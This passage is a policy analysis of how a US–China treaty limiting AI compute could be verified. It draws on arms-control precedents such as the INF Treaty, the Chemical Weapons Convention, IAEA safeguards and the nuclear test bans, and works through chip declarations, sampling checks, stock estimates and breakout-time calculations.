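The IAEA's history also shows a risk in that approach. Its comprehensive safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and this weakness lasted until after the 1991 Gulf War, when it became clear how close Iraq had come to a bomb. A weak system may therefore stay weak until a serious failure forces governments to repair it. If a compute treaty started with only a count of declared chips, its members might get used to this, and data centre owners would have good reason to defend it.

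### Deadlines that governments missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave each state 30 days from entry into force to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that had made them and the relevant parts of its chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The deadline for the first parties was 29 May 1997, and dozens missed it. Many had no law requiring companies to report and no clear idea which companies used the listed chemicals.

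The United States declared its weapons on time but made its industrial declaration three years later. The implementing law came in October 1998, but federal departments needed more than a year to write the regulations, and inspectors could not start visiting American chemical plants until May 2000. Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, did not become a party until December 1997, so the inspectorate spent its first months without access to the most important sites.

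Inspections at weapons sites elsewhere still began in June 1997. The treaty allowed more time for industry. Plants that handled certain dangerous chemicals were to have their first inspection within three years if possible, and inspections of most ordinary chemical plants would begin only in the fourth year.

These dates matter for MIRI's schedule, in which every owner of a covered cluster reports on day 1. Armed forces owned the INF missiles, and a minister could order a base commander to open the gate. Private companies own most AI chips, so they are more like the American chemical industry. If Congress and the responsible departments took as long over chips as they did over chemicals, many of the chips in the American declaration would be close to obsolete by the time it arrived. Congress and the departments could move faster in an emergency, but reporting on day 1 would require finished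 regulations as well as a statute.

### What a preparatory commission can do

The OPCW's quick first inspections owed much to work done before it existed. When governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, they also set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body with its own budget and staff. From February 1993 it met in The Hague, where it spent four years drafting inspection procedures, choosing equipment and planning the organisation. The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary did so in October 1996, which gave the commission a fixed date to work towards, and it used the remaining months to recruit and train the first inspectors.

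How useful a preparatory commission is depends on its mandate. The IAEA also had one for about a year before its first conference in 1957, but there was no agreed safeguards system for it to prepare. The INF Treaty didn't need a preparatory commission because the US and Soviet governments trained their own inspectors and settled the details in direct talks.

The test-ban commission began work in Vienna in 1997 on a global network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that could detect a nuclear explosion through vibrations, sound or radioactive particles. Member states have received data from it since 2000. The network was little more than half complete when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. By the early 2020s, about 300 of the 337 facilities had passed their certification tests.

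Building the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has taken a quarter of a century, a long time even for a network with stations in Antarctica and on remote islands. The builders had no hard deadline because the treaty had no date for entry into force. Inspectors may visit the site of a suspected test only once the treaty is in force, so the treaty's preparatory commission has only practised inspections in countries that invited it, including large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

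A compute treaty could give such a commission the preparatory work that MIRI assumes is done by day 1. If the treaty created the commission at signature, with money and staff, the two countries could do this work together while their legislatures debated ratification. Like the parties to the conventional forces treaty, they could also agree to apply some obligations provisionally, starting with a freeze on moving chips out of large data centres.

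A commission that took four years to get inspections working would give a cheat that long to hide chips. The best protection would be to trace chip sales and start monitoring chip factories before the treaty enters into force, even if the rest of the regime has to wait.

### Which advantages would carry over to chips

Having few parties helped the INF Treaty, and a compute treaty that started with the United States and China would have the same advantage. Chips that their companies use in third countries would complicate this, but the INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem. Many of its sites were in allied countries, and Soviet teams inspected American missiles in Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Before the first visits, American officials had to explain to these governments how the inspections would work and how intrusive they would be.

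Chips can be counted, but there are far more of them than there were items under the INF Treaty. The two sides' inventories came to 7,771 items, fewer than the chips in one cluster of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would count servers instead of chips. If two people needed two minutes to check a server's label against a list, five pairs could check the cluster's 1,250 servers in a little over eight hours, well within the 24 hours that an INF team had. At a site with 100,000 chips, this would take about three and a half days working around the clock, so the teams would have to check a random sample or stay longer. Neither method would prove that every server still contained all its chips.

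The INF inspectors also arrived with a good idea of what they would find, because the United States and the Soviet Union had watched each other's missile bases by satellite for years. Intelligence on the largest data centres could prepare inspectors in the same way. Wasil and colleagues warn, however, that national technical means, such as satellites, work less well when an owner spreads computing power across many smaller sites.

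Governments can make decisions now that will affect whether inspectors are trained in time. The US Army had Russian-speaking missile officers to spare in 1988, but few governments employ people who know how a large data centre works and also speak the other side's language. Technicians from the industry could fairly quickly learn to count servers, since this requires no knowledge of AI research, but a host would be wary of admitting people who had recently worked for its competitors.

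On this evidence, the two countries could probably count the chips at their largest declared data centres within one to three months of entry into force, if they had prepared for at least six months. MIRI's deadline of day 100 for clusters above 100 H100-equivalents is more demanding than anything these inspectorates achieved, because INF inspectors did not have to find thousands of small, privately owned sites. Checks on how the chips are used would probably take longer to set up than the 22 months CargoScan took.

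### How far to trust so few cases

The eight rows in the table represent perhaps four independent attempts to build an inspectorate. The same American agency or its successor carried out the inspections under INF, START I, New START and the conventional forces treaty, and each new set of inspections was easier to start because of the one before. Two other rows describe the IAEA at different stages. All of these attempts were in fields where governments had decades to think about verification.

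The cases also include only treaties whose parties had agreed to be inspected, so they leave out negotiations that failed. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests broke down in 1963 partly because the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Even the fastest case, the INF Treaty, looks slower when the time before agreement is counted. Harahan notes that the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before that treaty.

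## Whether the first declaration of chip stocks can be trusted

Counting the servers in a declared data centre shows inspectors whether its owner told the truth about that building, but not whether the declaration omits other buildings. Nuclear inspectors therefore distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed exists as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out.

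Suppose a government declares 1.4 million chips at 60 sites, and inspectors find every one of them. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the government also has 100,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. Inspectors could visit the 60 sites every week for years without finding the warehouse. To detect the omission, they have to look for outside evidence that conflicts with the declaration, such as a factory's shipping records.

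### Checking the chips on the list

In an appendix to the 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker works out how inspectors could check a register of AI chips. The design adapts methods that nuclear inspectors already use. Baker offers it as evidence that such checks are possible but does not recommend it as policy.

Every AI chip would have a unique identifier, and each state would tell an international organisation where its chips are. Chips good enough for a data centre could only be in factories, data centres, storage sites or places that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. This makes violations easier to prove, because inspectors who found a crate of AI chips in an ordinary office block would not have to show what anyone meant to do with them.

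During the visits, inspectors would pick identifiers from the register at random and ask the operator to produce those chips, to check whether any had left. They would also pick chips they saw in the server halls and look them up in the register, to find any that were undeclared. To prevent operators from claiming that a missing chip had just gone to another site, Baker suggests requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

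Random choice saves an enormous amount of work. If *m* chips have gone missing from a declared stock of *N*, and inspectors check *n* chips chosen at random, the probability that they discover at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 10,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of 1 million, each random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding one missing. The chance of finding at least one is 90 per cent after 230 checks and 95 per cent after 300. At two minutes a check, one pair of inspectors could do 230 in under eight hours, not counting travel between sites. For the same 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would need about 2,300 checks if 1,000 chips were missing, and well over 100,000 if only a single cluster of 16 were missing.

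Baker assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. If so, the owners would lose 23,000 chip-days to 230 checks, less than 0.01 per cent of what a million chips can do in a year. The method would also work for a much larger industry. For a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, Baker calculates that inspectors would need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious violation. The higher figure is about four times the number of items that IAEA inspectors examine each year when they take inventories of nuclear sites, which Baker roughly estimates at 140,000.

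The weak point of the first declaration is how each chip is identified, because a printed label proves little about the chip beneath it. Each H100 already contains a secret digital key that could identify it, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it is unclear how well the key is protected. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another chip pass for the original.

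Even perfect identifiers would only help to test the list, so a government that never registered the 100,000 chips in its warehouse would pass all of these checks. Baker's design has at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. Two or more should catch a state that secretly makes chips or moves them out of declared sites. Another two or more should find chips stored or used elsewhere, and the last is human sources such as whistleblowers.

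Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. However, the defences against hidden chips that Baker rates as at least 90 per cent effective are at factories and declared sites. They work only once monitoring has begun, so chips that a state set aside before the treaty took effect have already got past them. The design is therefore much more convincing for future chips than for the first declaration.

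### An account that should balance

Arithmetic provides a more general test of completeness. Chips come from a small number of factories, so a verifier can estimate how many a country should have:

chips made or imported − chips exported − chips that failed or that owners retired = chips that the country should declare.

If the declaration falls short of this total, some chips are missing or one of the estimates is wrong. Nuclear inspectors call such a gap "material unaccounted for".

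If a country has made or imported 2 million chips, exported 300,000 and retired 200,000, it should declare 1.5 million. If it declares 1.4 million, whether the gap of 100,000 is significant depends on how accurately the verifier knows the other numbers. The table shows the margin of error in three situations. In the first, the verifier has only outside estimates. In the second, auditors have seen the books of factories and importers. In the third, exporters and owners have also had to document every chip they shipped abroad or scrapped.

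| | Number of chips | Outside estimates | Supply audited | Everything audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 2,000,000 | ± 200,000 | ± 20,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ± 30,000 | ± 30,000 | ± 3,000 |
| Failed or retired | 200,000 | ± 100,000 | ± 100,000 | ± 10,000 |
| Should be declared | 1,500,000 | ± 226,000 | ± 106,000 | ± 23,000 |

Each margin in the bottom row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three margins above it. It is roughly the smallest hidden stock the verifier could notice. With outside estimates, the missing 100,000 chips are not evidence of a hidden stock, because the true total could easily be 1.4 million. After an audit of supply, the gap is still just inside the margin, because nobody knows how many chips have failed. Once everyone also has to document exports and scrapped chips, the gap is more than four times the margin, and the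 government has to explain it.

The calculation assumes that the three errors are independent, which is optimistic. An analyst who uses the same wrong price to estimate both imports and exports will get both wrong. Even if the errors are independent, a hidden stock of up to 23,000 chips could escape notice, more than twice the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

Auditors should start with the number they know least well, because the largest error dominates the total. This makes the clause on broken chips in MIRI's draft important. It counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, and it bars anyone from salvaging or reselling the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. These measures would control future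 scrap, but they could not provide certificates for chips that owners threw away before the treaty. In the first declaration, owners could therefore still claim that missing chips had broken.

### What outsiders know about today's stocks

Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of existing AI chips. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. It converts chips into H100-equivalents using their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which usually gives about the same ratios as the 16-bit speeds used earlier.

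| | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World, sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million, about 16 million of them in operation | Most of the figures behind it could be 1.5 times too high or too low |
| Five largest American owners | 14 million (71% of the world's stock) | – |
| China | 2 million (10%) | 1.6 to 2.9 million |
| Huawei's output in 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000 to 240,000 |
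| Huawei's output in 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000 to 620,000 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. It will already be well out of date, because the stock tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the underlying data cover only the largest designers of AI chips and don't account for chips that have gone out of service. Epoch AI thinks leaving out these retirements has had little effect so far, since most chips are new. A treaty inspectorate would still have to account for them, as the imaginary country shows.

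Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is a lower limit for American ownership, because other American companies own chips too. It does not show how much of the hardware is in the United States, which a treaty would need to know if it made each state declare the chips on its territory. No public source seems to have a good figure for that.

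Chinese inspectors would also have reasons to doubt an American declaration. Amazon designs its own AI chips and does not disclose how many it has. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had installed between 2 and 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, or roughly 1.3 to 2 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty about Trainium2 alone is about as large as the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China. Estimates for individual AI developers are no more precise. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google DeepMind at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

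The number of smuggled chips is the hardest part of China's stock to estimate. MIRI's 2025 draft put it at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. A newer estimate, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* dates to April 2026, is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This range is higher and, in relative terms, narrower. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the rest of the stock is about 1.3 million, the uncertainty about smuggling alone means the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

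Analysts also disagree about China's own production. You et al. estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, produced about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude those with TSMC processors or imported memory. Huawei had relied on both until the United States tightened its export controls. A treaty would have to define which chips count, or two honest governments could publish totals that differ by a factor of four.

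An exact count of Huawei's chips would not be enough to determine their computing power, because published speeds for its 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. A first declaration should therefore list chips by model and serial number, as MIRI's draft requires where these are available, and leave the conversion into H100-equivalents for later.

These public figures are too uncertain to reveal a hidden Chinese stock of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, such as the covert project of 500,000 that the AI Futures Project imagines in Plan A. Governments may know more, because American officials can order Nvidia to hand over serial numbers and customer records, and intelligence agencies may have sources inside smuggling networks. But outsiders cannot tell how much the US government knows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the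 government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

If Chinese owners registered smuggled chips by serial number, Nvidia could match the numbers with chips that its records place in other countries. A declaration that included several hundred thousand smuggled chips would be much easier to believe than one that included none. The owners would need a reason to come forward, since the serial numbers would also help American prosecutors trace the smugglers. The treaty could promise that neither government will use the register to punish past sales. Congress would probably oppose this, but without some such amnesty, smuggled chips will remain the largest gap in the declaration.

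### How three nuclear declarations fared

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn, it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors then had to find out whether a plant that had enriched uranium since the late 1970s could have produced more than the inventory listed. They used the operators' daily records to reconstruct the plant's output over its whole life. They compared the result with the uranium that had gone in and the waste that remained, and concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with the reconstructed output. The government did not admit that it had had bombs until March 1993, but it then opened the sites where it had built them.

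Chip factories keep records of every wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut), and the companies that test and package the chips have their own figures. An auditor can compare these records with the supply of parts. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component made mostly by two or three companies, so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 H100s. To hide past production of an Nvidia chip, someone would have to falsify the records of several companies in several countries so that they all matched.

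The South African case is the most encouraging of the three, but it depended on a government that wanted inspectors to believe it. South Africa had already given up its bombs, and it answered questions that a less willing state would have refused. The United States and China, by contrast, would still be competing. Factory records would also differ in value, because TSMC's are outside both countries' direct control, while those of a Chinese manufacturer with Chinese suppliers are all within reach of the government being inspected.

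In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea stated that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when it was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a number of years. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

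Baker notes that enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and finds no obvious counterpart in AI. Inspectors might be able to tell that an empty server hall once used a great deal of power, but not how many chips it held or which models they trained. They therefore have to rely on records instead of physical samples. The buyer and seller of chips usually keep separate records, and a government can more easily alter one set than both.

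Trade statistics already provide an example. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling. That caution is warranted, because not every server contains AI chips and customs offices often classify the same goods differently, so the gap is easier to explain innocently than the plutonium samples were.

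Inspectors can use sales records to check a country's chip register for omissions by sampling. They would draw 300 serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's sales to that country and look each one up in the register. If 1 per cent of the chips sold there were missing from the register, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Scher and colleagues propose spot checks on sales data, which would also spare companies from handing over their full customer lists. The method misses any chip recorded as sold to another country, so it works poorly for smuggled chips unless every importing country keeps a register.

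In North Korea, too, the samples proved that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. Estimates of the missing plutonium ranged from a few grams to enough for one or two bombs, and North Korea kept inspectors out of the sites where they might have narrowed the range. A discrepancy in a party's chip declaration would leave the same uncertainty about how many chips were missing. The treaty should therefore state in advance which records and buildings a party must open when its figures do not add up, because the party will be least willing to agree to this once inspectors have found a discrepancy.

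Iraq's case was different again, because the IAEA checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors found that material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on several methods of enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the research complex the inspectors visited. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

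Until then, the IAEA could in theory ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but, as Baker explains, governments expected it to do so only if it already had credible evidence of a violation, which was hard to get without going there. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, was meant to solve this problem. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and open more places to inspectors, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. In return, inspectors may reduce their routine visits to declared sites once they are confident that the state has no undeclared ones.

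The protocol came six years after the war, and each state can choose whether to accept it. A compute treaty should include similar rights from the start. Inspectors at a declared campus should at least be able to enter the neighbouring buildings, and they should not have to prove that a suspected site contains chips before asking to see it. Wider access in exchange for fewer routine visits could also suit data centre owners, who would lose less working time.

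Inspectors with wider access still need to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors were using special post-war powers. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the first lead in any of the four countries. Confidence that a chip declaration is complete will probably depend on intelligence to a similar degree, and a smaller country without its own intelligence agencies would have to rely on what others tell it.

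Intelligence agencies may also have less evidence to check a declaration against. Scher and Thiergart point out that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 data centres worldwide could already supply more than 10 megawatts. They doubt that agencies could reliably find clusters of this size, and conclude that verifiers should mainly track the chips instead of searching for the buildings.

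### Whether old chips still matter

Growth figures support the critics who call the search for existing chips wasted effort. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, estimates that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, with a likely range of 2.7 to 4.1. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have been 2.5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. After two more years of growth at that rate, the same stock would be less than 0.25 per cent of the total.

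New chips are also far easier to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that can make them, so inspectors could register each chip before it left the supply chain. If they registered every new chip and production kept growing at the same rate, the register would cover more than 90 per cent of the world's computing power after two years, even if nobody had found any old chips. On this view, an inspectorate with few staff should station them at the factories and accept a rough first declaration.

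MIRI replies that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, and improving algorithms strengthen that argument. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. Even if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the 8,100 left after two years could do the work of about 73,000.

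Those gains depend on the hidden project getting hold of the new algorithms, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. They also don't help the project overtake anyone. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that whoever has the most computing power may still have the most capable models, since everybody can use the better algorithms. Old chips therefore lose their importance only if the treaty's main purpose is to stop a cheat from taking the lead.

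Both sides of this argument have another reason to monitor the factories before the treaty enters into force. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world would have added about 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 alone, roughly three times the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to then. Every month without factory monitoring adds to the chips that inspectors must later trace from old paperwork.

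The critics also assume that production will keep growing, which the treaty itself might prevent. MIRI's draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, and would let the Executive Council cap the world's annual chip output. If factories only replaced chips that wore out, hidden chips would not shrink to a tiny fraction of the total, and a mistake in the first declaration would matter for as long as the hidden chips kept working. Under Plan A, the stock of monitored chips would grow, so the same mistake would matter less each year to the balance between rivals. A treaty that limits new chips more strictly therefore needs a more accurate first count of existing ones.

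## How limits can be staged to match what can be checked

While the first count is still rough, drafters can start with the limits inspectors can check and add the rest later. They can stage limits by the size of the chip cluster, by the size of the training run or by date. Many proposals combine these methods, each of which leaves a different gap.

Staging by cluster size brings large sites under monitoring before small ones. If monitoring began at 10,000 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep 90,000 chips out of it by housing them in ten buildings of 9,000 each. MIRI's draft forbids owners from splitting clusters to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the ten buildings to enforce the rule. Public information would be of limited help, because the data centres in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* hold 26 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI believes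 was in operation in March 2026.

A size limit also affects the United States and China unequally. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A first stage that covered only the largest sites would therefore apply mostly to American companies. Size limits also go out of date quickly. The world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since.

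Limits staged by training run are stricter for larger runs. MIRI's draft does not restrict small runs, requires supervision of medium ones and bans large ones. A developer could try to divide a banned run into several permitted ones, and inspectors would notice only if they knew what the chips were computing.

Staging limits by date gives governments and owners time to prepare, but a company that knows a ban will start in 18 months also has a strong incentive to rush to finish its largest training runs before then.

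### What the nuclear test bans left for later

The 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled partly over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, as Daley explains in War on the Rocks. The talks ended in a narrower treaty, signed that August, which left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside.

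Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for staging, and it reduced radioactive fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, where they carried out well over 1,000 more tests in the following decades. Something similar could happen under a treaty that limits training and leaves inference for later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate that developers can cut inference compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. The trade also works in reverse, so a developer barred from training a larger model can use more inference compute instead.

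The next step came in July 1974, when the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976. Both countries used the 21 months in between to test larger devices.

Analysts estimated a bomb's power from the shaking it caused, but the shaking also depended on the surrounding rock, so their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons might look like an illegal one of 300. The negotiators foresaw this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed that once both countries had ratified the treaty, they would exchange geological data and the results of past tests, which would have made the estimates more accurate. The US Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because of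 doubts about verification, so the countries did not exchange the data that might have reduced those doubts.

Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought that the Soviet tests complied. In 1988 the two countries tested a better method together. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, each using a cable buried near the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable showed how powerful the bomb was. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed such measurements for any test planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

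A joint experiment helped to end a dispute that had lasted more than a decade, which is an argument for testing the checks first. But both sides broadly kept to the limit for 14 years without ratified checks, which is an argument for early limits. The clearest mistake was to delay the calibration data until ratification. Under a compute treaty, each side could let the other's engineers measure the power use and network traffic of a few known training runs before any limit took effect. Monitors could then compare suspicious readings with those measurements.

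### Deadlines set as percentages

Two treaties from the 1990s required countries to disarm in stages, with a set percentage due by each deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention based the percentages on each country's declared stock of the most dangerous weapons, while the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe based them on the equipment each country had to give up.

| Treaty | Share due | Deadline | Result |
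|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1% | April 2000 | United States met it; Russia reached it in 2003 |
| | 20% | April 2002 | United States met it; Russia reached it in 2007 |
| | 45% | April 2004 | United States reached it in 2007, Russia in 2009 |
| | 100% | April 2007 | Russia finished in 2017, the United States in 2023 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 25% | November 1993 | Most parties met it |
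| | 60% | November 1994 | Most parties met it |
| | 100% | November 1995 | Most parties met it; Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus fell behind, and Russia kept too much equipment in its border regions |

Destroying nerve agent safely is much slower than disabling a tank, which a soldier with a cutting torch can do in an afternoon, because a government first has to build a special plant, often against local opposition. The United States and Russia missed the deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons because they had agreed to dates before they knew how long the plants would take, not because they wanted to keep the weapons. The convention allowed extensions of up to five years, and when both countries also missed the extended deadline of 2012, the other parties let the work continue under closer reporting.

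Some duties under a compute treaty are quick, like cutting up tanks. An owner can switch off a server hall or hand over a list of serial numbers within days. Fitting meters to hundreds of data centres, or building secure halls for chips from smaller clusters, is slower work, more like building a destruction plant. Negotiators could set firm dates for the quick duties and let a party extend the deadlines for the slow ones if it shows inspectors its progress.

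Percentage deadlines also reward incomplete declarations. Suppose that each party must bring 60 per cent of its declared chips under monitoring within a year. A government that declares all of its 1.5 million chips must cover 900,000, while one that has the same number but hides 100,000 must cover only 840,000 and, working at the same pace, will appear to be further ahead. A percentage deadline is therefore safest for chips that inspectors have already counted.

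### How long a hidden stock would need

To decide which limits are worth imposing at each stage, negotiators need to estimate a violator's breakout time:

breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × effective speed of each chip).

Scher and colleagues assume an effective speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. That is half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.5 times the conservative 16-bit estimate of 4 × 10¹⁴. A verifier should plan for the faster speed, since a violator would use it. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days, while 16 H100s would take about two years.

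Those times apply to the limit in MIRI's draft. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of the largest that Epoch AI lists (xAI's Grok 4), illustrates how long it would take to build something more capable than existing models. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and a violator hid 1.5 per cent of them, its 150,000 chips would finish the run in 77 days. A violator with 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 chips, would need a little over three years.

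The real stock is already larger. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of March 2026. It also reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 38 million by early December. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite a projection of about 200 million chips for the end of 2028, which the table treats as H100-equivalents.

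| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP with 1.5% hidden | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP with 0.1% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (assumed) | 77 days | 3.2 years |
| 20.2 million (March 2026) | 38 days | 19 months |
| 38 million (extrapolated to December 2026) | 20 days | 10 months |
| 200 million (projected for end of 2028) | 4 days | 58 days |

The percentage of chips that a verifier can safely miss therefore shrinks as the industry grows. A treaty that required verifiers to account for 99.9 per cent of the world's chips would give three years' warning with the assumed stock, but less than two months' with the stock projected for the end of 2028. Drafters should set the standard as a number of chips rather than a percentage.

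It also matters which country is hiding the chips. Hiding 1.5 per cent of the March 2026 total would mean hiding about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly a ninth of China's computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Epoch AI's study of customs records suggests that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share applies to the operating stock, 300,000 would be about 2 per cent of the American total. Chinese inspectors would therefore need a much more accurate count of American chips than American inspectors would need of Chinese ones.

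The formula can also be used in reverse to find which limits a verifier can support. Suppose the parties want 180 days to notice a secret run and respond. To have that much warning before a violator reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to rule out any hidden stock of more than 64 H100-equivalents, which no inspectorate could do in the first years. For 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have to rule out a hidden stock of more than about 64,000. That would be possible in the earlier example of a country with 1.5 million chips, where fully audited records give a margin of 23,000, but not with outside estimates that have a margin of 226,000.

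A low limit is still useful. Inspectors can enforce it at declared sites, and it gives the verifier time to catch violations elsewhere. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips might exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, but if models become dangerous only at 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have to keep training for about three more years to reach that point. However, nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and the amount changes over time.

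### Why a fixed threshold loosens

As developers find better methods, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed threshold *F* permits models that would have needed *F* × *gᵗ* at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the threshold to *F* ÷ *gᵗ*. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that, because of such efficiency gains, a run can comply with the treaty and still produce something the treaty was meant to prevent.

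MIRI uses a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, after two years the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that today need 9 × 10²⁴. Sixteen unmonitored H100s, which today need two years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, could then match its result in 81 days. The parties could compensate by lowering the limit to about 10²³ after two years, but if they kept lowering it at the same rate, it would reach 10²² after a little over four years. The draft requires no approval for runs below that level.

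The threefold figure comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also reports an estimate of 3.22 times a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75), based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are close together, with halving times of six to eight months, but one is a guess by the head of Anthropic.

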